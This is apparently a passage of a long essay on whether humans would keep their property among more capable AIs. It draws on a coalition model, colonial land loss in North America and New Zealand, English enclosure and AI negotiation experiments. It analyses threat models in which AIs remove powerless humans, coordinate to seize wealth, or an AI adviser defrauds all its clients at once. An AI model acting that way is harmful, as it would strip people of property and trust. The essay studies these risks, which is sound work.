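The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, modelled a version of the fear of being next in politics without enforceable promises. They gave each individual a level of power and asked which group would end up ruling. In their model, a ruling coalition must be strong enough to defeat any challenger. It must also be self-enforcing, meaning that no part of it could break away, throw out the rest and last as the new ruling coalition.

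In a simple version, a group with more than half the total power can expel everyone else. Those who remain divide all the resources in proportion to their power, so each prefers a coalition with as little total power as possible. The ruling coalition is therefore the least powerful one that can expel the others and would not then expel any of its own members. If no smaller coalition meets both conditions, everyone stays.

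Suppose three agents have powers 3, 4 and 5. Any two can expel the third. But if 3 and 4 expelled 5, 4 would then expel 3, the weaker of the two. Agent 3 foresees this and refuses to join. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason. No agent is stronger than the other two together, so all three survive.

If a fourth agent with power 0.1 is added, the original three can expel it safely, because they already know that they can live with one another. The fourth agent can't find better allies. If it joined agents 3 and 4 against agent 5, then once 5 was gone, agent 4 would outweigh the other two by 4 to 3.1 and could take everything. So the weak agent is expelled, and the others have no reason to fear being next.

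If the fourth agent has power 1.5, it survives and agent 5 is expelled. Agents 1.5, 3 and 4 have a combined power of 8.5, which beats 5. Agent 4 can't dominate this group, because the other two have 4.5 between them. Any two members could expel the third, but the stronger of the two could then expel the weaker, so the weaker refuses. Agents 3 and 4 could have kept agent 5 and expelled agent 1.5 instead. They prefer the weaker coalition because it gives agent 3 35% of the resources instead of 25%, and agent 4 47% instead of 33%.

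In this example, the weak agent needs a power greater than 1, the gap between the agents with powers of 3 and 4. It is expelled if its power is 0.9 and safe if its power is 1.1. A much weaker agent can be useful when two stronger ones are closely matched. If three agents have powers of 300, 301 and 500, a fourth with a power of only 2 survives, because the agent with 300 needs its help to outweigh the agent with 301.

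The model supports a limited version of Assadi's claim. The strong spare a weak party if they need it to balance one another, but not just because it is weak or belongs to the same society. Humans with no power to affect disputes between AIs would be like the agent with power 0.1, and the AIs could remove them without upsetting the balance among themselves. Humans who controlled something that could tip a contest between two AIs, such as a power supply, might be like the agent with power 1.5. An agent with power 13 could expel agents with powers 3, 4 and 5 together and rule alone, which is Assadi's case of a single dominant AI.

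Binding promises would remove the weak agent's protection, which depends on the others being unable to trust each other. If agents 3 and 4 could commit never to turn on each other, they would have 7 of the 13.5 units of power, enough to expel agents 5 and 1.5. Agent 3 would then get 43% of the resources and agent 4 would get 57%, so both would do better than in the coalition that included the weak agent. This is the danger in the checkable promises that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

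The model leaves out production and any losses from a purge. In a real economy, a weak member whose work the others valued might be safe even if their presence didn't affect the balance of power. The model also assumes that everybody knows how powerful everyone is. If agents 3 and 4 weren't sure which of them was stronger, they might keep more allies than they needed.

### What the disagreement depends on

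Speed matters partly because it determines how much AIs own when they first become able to seize human property. In a slow transition, they might have decades of savings to lose. If they gained overwhelming force within a few months, they would have almost nothing at risk, and according to the table, humans have no protection when they hold most of the wealth. Assadi says his proposal becomes less useful the faster AI advances. On AXRP, he put the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5–10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the risk that remains even with property rights comes from the possibility that one AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, rapidly outgrows the rest of the economy.

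The two sides also expect different numbers of independent agents. Yudkowsky and Soares count any number of copies as one AI if they all work toward the same end. A million programs running on three models might then be only three parties, or one if the three agreed to build a common successor. They don't claim to know that a single AI will dominate, but they think a plan is weak if it needs many competing AIs. Assadi expects many kinds of AI with different skills, some working inside organisations that also include people.

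The sharpness of the line between humans and AIs is the hardest of these facts to judge in advance, because it depends on what AIs would infer from each other's conduct. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to see a human owner the way a farmer's neighbours see a hen. For Assadi to be right, a fair number of AIs would have to see the human owner as an early model of themselves.

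## What happened when unequal societies met

Both sides of the dispute appeal to the history of conquest. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people have often ignored the property of other cultures. Assadi replies that conquerors usually took less than people suppose, and took the most when a far more sophisticated society suddenly met one with which it shared no legal system. North America is a good test of this claim because settlers and Indian nations traded, fought and signed contracts there for nearly three centuries.

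### Buying land and fighting for it

In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Anderson and McChesney asked why settlers sometimes bought Indian land and sometimes fought for it. According to The American Conservative's account of their model, the choice depended on the relative costs of fighting and negotiating. Fighting was easier for a side with better weapons, and so more likely. Negotiating was easier where other tribes recognised a tribe's land rights, because a buyer then knew whom to pay.

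Who pays for a war also affects whether the two sides fight or trade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tract is worth 100 to either side and that settlers would win a war over it 60% of the time. War would cost the settlers 30 and the Indian nation 20, so the settlers can expect to gain 30 from fighting and the nation 20. Negotiating a sale costs 30 in total, which leaves 70 to divide. That is more than the combined 50 they could expect from war, so they trade.

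If distant taxpayers cover 25 of the settlers' 30 in war costs, the war is as destructive as before, but the settlers can now expect 55 from fighting. The nation still expects 20. Together they would need 75 to prefer a sale, but a sale leaves only 70, so the settlers fight.

In 1792, Thomas Jefferson wrote that a war on behalf of a few intruders on Indian land would cost other Americans a thousand times what the settlements were worth. He thought it would be cheaper and more just to send soldiers against the intruders.

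The International Center for Law & Economics' summary of *Raid or Trade?* describes frequent treaties and few battles from the founding of the United States to about 1830, and mostly warfare afterward. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* repeats the journalist John Tierney's account, which dates the change to around 1840 and connects it with the standing army of the Mexican War. Before then, settlers usually had to fight for land themselves or rely on local militias. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and their number rose sharply after the army expanded in the Civil War. A review from the Independent Institute attributes to Anderson the stronger claim that Indian wars increased after the Civil War because a standing army needed someone to fight.

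The army is probably only part of the explanation. The United States was already using regular soldiers against the Cherokee and the Seminoles in the 1830s. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, which increased both the demand for land and the settlers' ability to take it by force. Congress prohibited new treaties in 1871, so a count of treaties can't show how much bargaining continued after that.

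Force also affected the terms of peaceful deals. In the example, the settlers would leave the nation up to 40 if they had to pay for a war themselves, but at most 15 if taxpayers paid most of the cost. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) concluded from the treaties that the government used its superior military strength to lower the price of Indian land.

Settlers who didn't need their neighbours' land could live beside them peacefully. The French Acadians around the Bay of Fundy farmed mainly tidal marshes that they had drained themselves. They lived peacefully beside the Mi'kmaq for more than a century, until Britain deported most of the Acadians in 1755.

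### A market with one side's rules

The legal historian Stuart Banner argues in *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005) that every transfer of land combined law and power. By the late seventeenth century, English officials accepted in principle that Indians owned North America and that anyone who wanted land had to buy it. But the buyers made the law, and as they grew stronger, they changed it so that Indians sold more land at lower prices.

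At first the English had good reasons to pay. They were too weak to seize the land, and the French were competing with them for Indian allies. Like the weak agent in the coalition model, the Indian nations were valuable because two stronger parties needed help against each other. This rivalry ended in 1763, when France gave up its claims in eastern North America. Britain still tried to restrain its settlers and that year prohibited them from settling west of the Appalachians, but George Washington told his agents to buy land there in secret.

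Independence removed London's restraint. The historian Eric Foner (2006), in a review also titled *How the Indians Lost Their Land*, explains that the new governments answered to voters who wanted Indian land. Federal officials first claimed that the nations that had sided with Britain had forfeited their land. Enforcing this claim meant constant, expensive war, so by the 1790s officials had gone back to buying land.

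A gap in bargaining skill does not explain Indians' loss of land well. In the 1760s a colonial land dealer complained that Indians had become so shrewd that buyers could hardly get land without overpaying. But a 1790 act allowed purchases only by federal treaty, so sellers could not look for a better offer. The rule began partly as protection. Britain had adopted a version of it in 1763 to reduce disputes over private purchases, and chiefs from 24 nations agreed to it the next year.

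The Supreme Court then narrowed Indian nations' rights to their land in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), a case to which no Indian nation was a party. One side claimed land in Illinois that Indians had sold to private buyers in the 1770s, while the other had bought it from the federal government in 1818. The Court ruled for the government's buyer. Chief Justice John Marshall held that Indians had a right to occupy and use their land, but that European discovery had ended their power to sell it to whomever they pleased.

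Congress also changed the rules. In 1807 it authorised military force against squatters, but the government seldom used it. As squatters gained political influence, Congress gave them the first right to buy the land they occupied, temporarily in 1830 and permanently in 1841. In 1862 it granted a railway company land along a route through Indian territory and promised in the same act to extinguish the Indian titles "as rapidly as may be".

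Foner thinks Banner plays down the violence. He objects that Banner gives no figures for his claim that purchase transferred much more land than conquest. It would also be hard to decide which transfers to count as purchases. After American troops defeated an Indian force at Fallen Timbers in 1794, the federal government paid the defeated side for most of Ohio under a treaty, which could be counted as either a purchase or a conquest.

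### The Cherokee and the fear of precedent

Assadi uses the Cherokee to argue that expropriation wasn't clearly in the Americans' interest. In his account, Jefferson wanted Indians to take up modern farming so they would need less land, and this worked well for the Cherokee. Andrew Jackson's administration later removed them because of racist ideology and because it lacked the police to keep white people off their land.

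Jefferson's policy rested on a mistake, since, as Foner notes, Indians had been farming for centuries. But by the late 1820s the Cherokee had much in common with their white neighbours, including a written constitution, a newspaper and productive farms, some of which used slave labour. They had far fewer people and much less force than the United States, but their ability to reason was hardly inferior.

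The Cherokee went to court when Georgia passed laws to take over their territory. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice Marshall called them a "domestic dependent nation" and held that the Supreme Court couldn't hear their case because they were not a foreign state. A year later, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, the Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia defied the ruling, and President Jackson didn't enforce it.

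In 1835 federal officials signed a removal treaty with a minority of Cherokee who had agreed to go west. The Cherokee government protested that the signers had no authority, but the Senate ratified the treaty. In 1838 soldiers rounded up those who had stayed, and thousands died during the removal, known as the Trail of Tears. The government used about 7,000 troops, so its failure to keep settlers out can't have been due only to a lack of capacity.

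There is little sign that the Cherokee removal made other American landowners doubt their own titles, as it should have if the fear of being next affected landowners broadly. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in 1840 that the love of property was nowhere keener than in the United States. White Georgians could treat the Cherokee as a special case, and many gained from the removal because the state gave out Cherokee land by lottery.

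Assadi says that removal made other Indian nations less willing to trust American offers and worsened the later wars. The policy had already led to a war with the Seminoles, who refused to leave Florida. That war lasted from 1835 to 1842 and killed about 1,500 American soldiers and a similar number of Seminoles. These consequences hurt the United States, but the people most likely to identify with the victims were too weak to make the government change course.

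Events in Michigan fit Assadi's hopes better. In the late 1830s officials pressed roughly 8,000 Indians there to move west, but only 651 went. By 1850 about 6,000 lived on reservations or on land they had bought at public sales, partly with payments for land they had given up earlier. The buyers held the same kind of title as the settlers. But settlers also wanted land in Michigan less than land in Georgia.

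In California, the stronger side could not control its own members. In 1851, more than a hundred Native nations signed treaties in which they gave up about 66.5 million acres and kept 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost the 8.5 million acres as well. Senator John Weller of California said that the reserved land contained minerals and that the whole United States Army couldn't keep miners off it. By his account, even a president who wanted to keep the bargain could not have.

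### Measuring the loss

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) used treaties, court records, government archives and the tribes' own publications to compare the earliest documented lands of tribes in the contiguous United States with their lands today. Tribal land fell from about 7 million square kilometres to 427,000, a loss of 93.9%, if land used by several tribes is counted only once. The loss is 98.9% if shared land is counted once for each tribe that used it.

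They also found that 42.1% of the tribes have no land that the federal or a state government recognises. The rest have on average 2.6% of their former area, and half of them have 0.4% or less.

The method has errors in both directions. It counts a tribe that once had territory anywhere in a county as having had the whole county, but measures modern land by much smaller census areas, which exaggerates the loss. Other errors understate it, because the historical sources miss some Indian land and the modern total includes large statistical areas in Oklahoma where other people own much of the land. These errors make the exact percentages uncertain, but they seem very unlikely to change the conclusion that tribes lost nearly all their land.

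The remaining land also gets about 23% less rain on average and is less likely to lie over oil or gas, though it is lower and less rugged, which may suit farming. According to Foner, the Indian population within the country's borders had fallen from millions to 250,000 by 1900, and most survivors lived in extreme poverty on reservations. The United States had kept order among its settlers and grown rich, but it had not given Indian nations protection or a secure subsistence.

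### New Zealand

In New Zealand, the British started with a clearer legal commitment. Māori had muskets and far outnumbered the settlers in 1840, when many chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. The treaty promised Māori possession of their land and gave the Crown the first right to buy it. *Conquest by Contract* (Banner, 2000) reports that Māori owned over 60 million acres in 1800 but only 7 million by 1911. The government confiscated a few million acres after the mid-nineteenth-century wars, and the British bought nearly all the rest of the land Māori lost. Yet Māori ended up almost as poor as Aboriginal Australians or North American Indians.

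Banner argues that this would have happened even if every buyer had been honest and every seller had understood the deal and invested the money wisely. He blames the rules of the market, which determined who could buy, who could sell and who paid the costs.

For most of the period from 1840 to 1865, only the Crown could buy Māori land in New Zealand. If a block was worth 400 to its Māori owners and 1,000 to settlers, competition between settlers would have pushed the price towards 1,000. As the only buyer, the Crown could offer slightly more than 400 and resell it at a profit. Richard Boast writes in *Te tango whenua*, his encyclopedia account of Māori land loss, that the Crown acquired about two-thirds of the country in this period. He thinks the Crown adopted the rule mainly because other British colonies had it, and partly to protect Māori from private buyers.

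After 1865 private buyers could compete for Māori land once its owners had proved their title in the new Native Land Court. Surveys alone could easily cost 20–25% of a block's value, and owners also paid court fees and their own lodging in distant towns. The law allowed only ten names on a title. Lawmakers may have intended the ten to be trustees, but the ten became the legal owners and could sell land that belonged to many other people. A reform in 1873 listed every owner. Government agents then bought individual shares and had the court divide the block, sometimes repeating this until Māori owned almost none of it.

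Helping the stronger party did not reliably protect the weaker one. Boast notes that the confiscations of the 1860s took land from tribes that had fought for the government as well as from those that had fought against it.

Much later, New Zealand enforced part of the bargain. The Ngāi Tahu people of the South Island had sold a huge area of land between 1844 and 1864, and the government had failed to leave them adequate reserves. In 1975 Parliament created a tribunal to investigate breaches of the treaty. In 1998 Ngāi Tahu received an apology and a NZ$170 million settlement, a small fraction of what they had lost. By then Māori had votes, members of Parliament and supporters among other New Zealanders.

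Other late claims failed. Foner mentions that a New York court awarded the Cayuga Nation $248 million in 2001 for illegal land seizures two centuries earlier. By the time Foner wrote, an appeals court had thrown out the award, ruling in 2005 that the claim was too old.

### Tasmania and India

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of total expropriation that clearly served the conquerors' interests. The British had a large advantage in force. They claimed to rule the Aboriginal people under British law, but their courts would not accept Aboriginal testimony, so in practice the two groups shared no legal order. Assadi says negotiation was impossible because the Aboriginal people had no authorities to negotiate with.

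Aboriginal fighters in Tasmania killed more than 200 colonists in the war of the 1820s and early 1830s. The government then sent George Augustus Robinson to persuade the remaining groups to give up, and about 200 people went to Flinders Island. In 1846 some of the exiles wrote in a petition to Queen Victoria that they had made an agreement with Robinson and the governor and had kept their part of it. Henry Reynolds argues in *Fate of a Free People* (1995) that the war ended in a negotiated settlement. It is unclear exactly what Robinson promised and how much choice the Tasmanians had. But he did bargain with them, and they had no way to make the government keep its promises.

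Most of the exiles died, many from disease, and only 47 were left when the settlement closed in 1847. Thousands of people today descend from Aboriginal Tasmanians, many through women who lived with sealers on the islands of Bass Strait, so Assadi is wrong that the Tasmanians "gradually died out". He is right that they lost almost all their land.

India is his main contrast, and he is right that the British left much more property there in its owners' hands. More than 500 princely states still covered about two-fifths of the territory in 1947. Britain's greatest advantage in India was coordination. It governed with few of its own people and depended on Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. The East India Company annexed several states in the 1840s and 1850s, and the resentment this caused contributed to the rebellion of 1857. Many princes stayed loyal, and the next year Queen Victoria promised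 to respect their rights. Unlike the Aboriginal Tasmanians on Flinders Island, the princes could be useful allies or dangerous enemies.

People who kept their titles didn't always keep the income. In 1793 the East India Company recognised the landlords of Bengal as owners, but it set their tax at about nine-tenths of the rent it expected them to collect, and auctioned the estates of those who fell behind. After independence, India's princes gave up their states in return for pensions and the right to keep their private property, but India abolished the pensions in 1971.

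### Married women's property

Married women gained property rights in the nineteenth century without any force of their own. Under English common law, which most American states had adopted, a wife's wages and movable goods belonged to her husband, and he controlled her land. Mississippi passed a limited reform in 1839, and New York passed a broader one in 1848. In England, an act of 1870 let wives keep their earnings, and another in 1882 let them own property much as unmarried women did. Women had campaigned for reform, but they could not vote for the legislatures that passed these laws, and men enforced the laws.

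As husbands, these men might lose control of their wives' money, but as fathers they could stop a reckless son-in-law from spending what they had given a daughter. Rich English families had long used trusts for this purpose, and the reforms gave other women some of the same protection. Mississippi's law dealt largely with slaves, and it kept those a white wife owned from being taken by her husband's creditors.

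*Women's Liberation: What's in It for Men?* (2009), by the economists Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt, models men's conflicting interests in women's rights. In the model, a man would rather his own wife had no rights, but he wants his daughters to have them. He also gains if other men's wives have more say, because they then get more education for their children, whom his own children will marry. When education becomes valuable enough, men vote to share power. The model can't show how much this mattered compared with women's campaigning, but it explains how people with a monopoly on force might give up some of their power without being threatened.

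Hume thought women could break up the alliance of men by winning over individual men. Family ties had a similar effect, because they gave men reasons to side with women as well as with other men. Few Georgia voters had Cherokee daughters, so few had this kind of reason to side with the Cherokee.

### What people can't show about other agents

All the parties in these cases were human. They could marry, form alliances, and learn each other's languages, weapons and laws within a generation.

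The surviving evidence is also uneven. Banner points out that a purchase left a document but other ways of occupying land did not, so even a complete archive would exaggerate how much land settlers bought. Farrell and colleagues warn that smaller, unrecognised tribes may be missing from their data. Peoples that disappeared entirely are missing from the record of petitions and legal claims, because they left no descendants to make them.

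These limits make the cases that went well less reassuring. Britain needed the Indian princes, wives had fathers who cared about them, and Ngāi Tahu could win support from voters who regarded them as fellow citizens. A stronger party that needed no help from the weak, had no family among them and could put down any rebellion might have none of these reasons to protect them. The surviving evidence also probably understates the harm, because the most complete losses would have left the fewest witnesses.

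But the same limits also weaken the alarming cases. Settlers wanted the land where Indians lived, and epidemics weakened Indian nations while they were bargaining. Neither need be true of artificial agents. Racial ideology also led colonisers to take land when, as Assadi argues, it may not have been worth the cost. Settlers arrived with their own courts and loyalties, whereas Assadi expects AIs to develop gradually inside organisations and property systems that they share with people.

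Sharing institutions with a stronger society is important, but the Cherokee case shows that it may not be enough. The Cherokee had dealt with the United States through treaties for decades, and they won in its highest court. The ruling did not save their land, because nobody with enough force to uphold it stood to lose much if Georgia ignored it.

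## Losing property within the rules

The Cherokee lost their land because Georgia ignored the law. A party much better at reasoning and bargaining than its counterpart might never need to ignore it. It could take most of the gain from every deal, win more of its lawsuits and influence the content of the law, while the weaker party kept all its formal rights.

### Better bargains

In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had Claude buy and sell belongings for its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the experiment. Each of 69 employees in San Francisco got $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their Claude agents then haggled with one another on the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

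Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model, represented every employee. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, less capable model. Anthropic kept this difference secret until the end. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later met to exchange the goods.

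For the same item, Opus sold for $2.68 more than Haiku on average and bought for $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect after Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

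The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. In an ordinary market, the seller of the bike would never find out about the $65, but Anthropic showed people their results from all four markets and asked them to rank them. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. The results differed in which items people got as well as in price, so somebody who wanted a snowboard might not care about a few dollars.

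This was a small, low-stakes pilot in a friendly market, with volunteers from one AI company. The price gaps come from all four markets, three of which were simulations. Anthropic also warns that the models influenced which sales took place, so the estimates may be too high if Opus simply found better opportunities. Because so few people ranked their results, the pilot could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

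Weaker agents also did worse in other experiments, though less consistently. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), older models negotiated over cars, electronics and houses. Weak sellers facing a strong buyer received 9.5% less than a strong seller, and weak buyers paid about 2% more. Some buyers' agents revealed their budgets early and then accepted prices above retail.

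Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bought from the smaller GPT-5-mini, it took 52% of the joint gain. When they swapped roles, GPT-5-mini took only 35% as the buyer. Unequal pairs produced about as much joint gain as equal ones, which fits Coase's point that a shrewder bargainer can take more without making the group poorer.

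Across companies, however, the more capable model didn't always win. Alibaba's most advanced Qwen model kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the leading models of Google and OpenAI. How patient each agent was instructed to be affected the split far more than how capable it was. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) likewise found no consistent link between a model's size and how well it bargained. But every model did worse when it bought from a monopoly.

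Competition can protect a poor bargainer. Suppose a machine costs 40 to make and is worth 100 to a buyer. A lone seller that bargains brilliantly might get 99. If a rival offers the same machine for 45, the first seller can't charge more than that, however well it argues. In the same way, most people can shop in supermarkets without any skill at haggling. The protection disappears if the sellers collude, or if the law allows only one buyer, as it did for Māori land, or only one seller.

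Even at a price of 99, the buyer is better off by 1. Bad bargaining alone deprives people of the gains from trade but not of what they already had. They lose existing property when they misunderstand a deal, or when they need food or rent money so badly that they have to trade on any terms.

Weak agents often misunderstand contracts. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the least capable group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, despite instructions to refuse them. The most capable group never did. Two older models that don't reason through a problem before answering made nearly all the mistakes. A person reading a contract drafted by a far more capable party might be in much the same position as those two models.

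### Better use of the courts

Someone who has signed a bad contract can sue, but the other side may have been in court many times before. Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) distinguishes "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, from "repeat players", who handle many similar cases. An injured driver is usually a one-shotter, and her insurance company is a repeat player. The company writes the contract with future disputes in mind. It employs specialists, knows how the court works and can withstand losing a case. It can also settle the cases it expects to lose and fight those likely to set a favourable precedent.

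Suppose a thousand customers each have a claim of 100 against a company, and one victory in court would let them all collect. The company stands to lose 100,000. Without breaking any rule, it can offer the customer with the best case 500 to settle. She has every reason to accept, since that is five times her claim, but the other 999 customers then never get their precedent.

Most later studies of American appeals found that the stronger side won more often. *Do the Haves Come Out Ahead Over Time* found that in federal appeals from 1925 to 1988, repeat players with strong organisations were much more likely to win than one-shotters with fewer resources. The sociologist Stanton Wheeler and colleagues had earlier found a smaller advantage for the stronger side in 16 state supreme courts from 1870 to 1970.

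*Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals* (Szmer, Songer and Bowie, 2016) combined case data with interviews of more than 60 judges. It found that repeat players owe part of their advantage to hiring better lawyers, who independently improve their chances of winning. The federal government had the largest advantage.

More experience in court doesn't always mean more wins. *Whither repeat players?* (2023) looked at 9.8 million Russian commercial disputes and found that firms that went to court often generally did worse. It attributes this to firms with unfair business practices being sued again and again.

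Win rates leave out disputes that people settle or never bring. The customer who took the 500, for example, wouldn't appear as a loss for the company. In *A Classic at 25*, the legal scholar Richard Lempert argued that success in court explains relatively little of why powerful people do so well in social life.

The advantage Galanter described also doesn't require superior reasoning. An AI system that handled millions of similar disputes could test arguments, compare judges and remember every outcome, while each person on the other side would start with no such experience. The gap would be partly due to a lack of coordination, and the weaker parties could narrow it by acting together. Galanter thought that organising one-shotters into groups that could act as repeat players was among the more promising reforms.

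### Control over what the rules say

Besides using courts well, a party with enough money can change how they decide. *The Injustice of Inequality* (Glaeser, Scheinkman and Shleifer, 2003) models societies in which rich people subvert the courts through bribes, intimidation or political influence. If one party is much richer and the courts are open to pressure, that party can expect to win whether or not it is in the right. Other people invest less because they foresee this.

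In an invented example, a small owner can spend 60 on a crop worth 100. Her rich neighbour could seize the crop and pay 30 for a friendly ruling. If she could also spend 30 on influence, the two payments might cancel out and he would have no reason to try. But she has nothing left after planting, so she doesn't plant. The group loses a gain of 40, and the neighbour gets no crop to seize. Everyone might be better off if he couldn't influence the court, but he can't credibly promise not to.

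The three economists found that more unequal countries grew more slowly where the rule of law was weak, but not where it was strong. This fits the model, though a comparison of countries can't rule out other explanations. They also discussed the United States in the late nineteenth century and the former communist countries in the 1990s, where wealthy businessmen could often buy the decisions they wanted.

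A stronger party has some reason to leave the courts honest, because corrupting them damages investment. That reason is weaker when the victims are rentiers, because their property can change hands with little loss of production.

Parliamentary enclosure in England lawfully transferred property on a large scale. In many villages, farmers worked scattered strips in open fields and grazed animals on common land. Enclosure replaced this system with separate, privately controlled plots. From the seventeenth century to the early twentieth, Parliament passed more than 5,200 enclosure bills covering about 6.8 million acres, a fifth of England. It passed most of them between 1750 and 1850.

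Enclosure usually began with a petition from local landowners. Parliament looked for consent from the owners of most of the land by value, often three-quarters or more, so a few large owners could outvote the rest of a village. Commissioners then surveyed the parish and gave each person with a legal right a plot in exchange for it. Owners had to share the legal costs and fence their new land, which was proportionally more expensive for small plots. A cottager with a right to graze one cow might get a plot too small to feed it. People who had used the common by habit, without a legal right, usually got nothing.

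Historians have argued for more than a century about who gained from enclosure. J. L. and Barbara Hammond argued in *The Village Labourer* (1911) that it ruined small farmers, cottagers and squatters. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), called enclosure "a plain enough case of class robbery", carried out under rules that a parliament of property owners had made. J. D. Chambers and G. E. Mingay replied in *The Agricultural Revolution* (1966) that commissioners generally treated legal owners fairly, and that enclosed farms still needed plenty of workers.

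Historians disagree partly about how many people had anything to lose from enclosure. J. M. Neeson found in *Commoners* (1993) that many villagers in Northamptonshire had used common rights and lost real independence without them. Leigh Shaw-Taylor found in 2001 that few farm labourers in the places he studied had owned such rights at the time of enclosure.

Historians also disagree about whether enclosure made farming more productive. Robert Allen argued in 1982 that it mainly moved income from tenant farmers to landowners through higher rents. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (2022), by Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer, found that enclosure raised crop yields and made landholding more unequal. If this is correct, both sides are partly right. A change in the law can increase output and still leave some people with less than they had, because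 the procedure doesn't require the winners to compensate everyone who loses.

The commissioners respected legal title. The people most exposed were those whose living depended on customs the law didn't recognise. Most villagers also couldn't vote for the Parliament that decided which rights counted. People who can still vote and tax have some defence against such laws, as long as those powers remain effective.

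### What the law does for weaker parties

Courts already have remedies for people who can't protect themselves in a bargain. Each remedy depends on a judge's ability to recognise certain facts, and some require much more of the judge than others.

Under the rules on incapacity, a child can usually cancel a contract, and so can an adult who was too ill or confused to understand it. A judge decides whether an adult lacked capacity by comparing them with an ordinary adult, often with a doctor's help. That comparison wouldn't help an ordinary adult who signs a contract with a far more capable party. The law could treat every human as incapable in such deals, but then the stronger party could never rely on a human's signature and might refuse to trade with humans. Restricting what weaker parties can sign also restricts whom they can sell to, as the American ban on private purchases of Indian land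 did.

Unconscionability lets a court refuse to enforce a contract that is shockingly one-sided. The best-known American case is *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965). Ora Lee Williams had bought household goods on credit from one shop for years. Under the contract, she didn't fully own any of them until she had paid off all of them. When she fell behind after buying a stereo, the shop tried to repossess everything. The appeals court held that a contract could be unenforceable if one side had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favoured the other. It sent the case back for a new decision.

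A judge can see what is wrong with that clause once somebody explains it. A more skilful drafter could write fifty clauses that look normal individually and cause harm only in combination, or only after a price change that the drafter foresaw and the judge didn't. The judge would also need to know what a fair contract would look like, which is difficult if only the stronger party understands the business.

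Enforcing a fiduciary duty can require less insight from a court. Fiduciaries, such as trustees, lawyers and company directors, must put someone else's interests ahead of their own. In the English case *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. The court made him hand over the lease and the profits, though it found no fraud. The judge didn't have to work out whether the trustee had tried hard enough to persuade the landlord, because it was enough that he had profited from his position.

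A flat ban on profiting is therefore much easier to enforce against a clever fiduciary than a duty to give good advice. But someone still has to find the profit, and if a trustee sells the property for too little to a company it secretly controls, the accounts may show only an unlucky sale.

Trusts and guardianship go further by having someone else make decisions for the weaker party. In a trust, the trustee holds the title and manages the property for the beneficiary, so a swindler can't simply talk the beneficiary into signing it away. A guardian makes decisions for a person whom a court has found unable to make them. Both depend on the trustee or guardian being honest, or on a court checking what they do.

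A remedy can also fail when the judge is able to see the abuse. The Osage of Oklahoma were among the richest people in the world in the early 1920s because they owned the oil under their land. Federal law restricted many of them from spending their own income, and county courts appointed guardians for them, usually local white lawyers and businessmen. Many guardians stole from the accounts or sold their wards goods at inflated prices. The abuse wasn't especially subtle, but the judges who were supposed to stop it belonged to the same community as the guardians and had little reason to look closely.

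### Hiring an equally capable advocate

People already hire lawyers and financial advisers who know more than they do. Some writers who expect humans to do well under shared property rights think people could also hire AI advisers as capable as the AIs they deal with. These advisers would compete for clients and build track records, and they could cost far less than human professionals.

Cheap legal advice would most help people who now have no lawyer. It may help less in top-level cases, where both sides already have good ones. According to Bloomberg Government's *Even Superstar Supreme Court Litigators Can’t Win Them All*, leading Supreme Court advocates charge more than $2,000 an hour and give their clients only a slight edge. Even against an equally good advocate, the company in the earlier example could still buy off the customer with the best case.

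A capable advocate could make the older legal remedies work better. A trap spread across fifty clauses is hard to find, but may be fairly easy to understand once someone explains it. The advocate could use an example to show how the clauses combine so that someone loses their house, and the judge could check each step without having to trust the advocate.

Some advice can't be checked this way. Suppose one AI tells a client to sign a long contract and another tells her not to. They agree about everything she can verify in the next three months but disagree about what will happen in five years. Each says its view rests on far more experience than it could explain to her. To choose between them, she would have to understand so much that she would hardly need their advice.

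Supporters of AI advocates reply that most claims can be tested with some effort and time. If two advisers predict different outcomes in five years, they probably also disagree about something that will happen sooner, and their client can wait to see who was right. This seems reasonable for ordinary investments, where signs of trouble tend to appear early. It helps less with a decision she can't reverse, or when a dishonest adviser predicts accurately for years to win her trust.

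A long record of honest service to individual clients is poor evidence about what an adviser would do if it could take everything on the same day. Suppose an adviser has a thousand clients who each own 100 and pay a fee of 1 a year, and it would lose them all if it were caught stealing. If it values next year's income at 95% of this year's, its reputation is worth 19,000 in future fees. Robbing one client would bring in 100, so the adviser does better by staying honest if the chance of being caught is above about half a percent. Robbing all thousand at once would bring in 100,000, which would be profitable even if it were certain to be caught.

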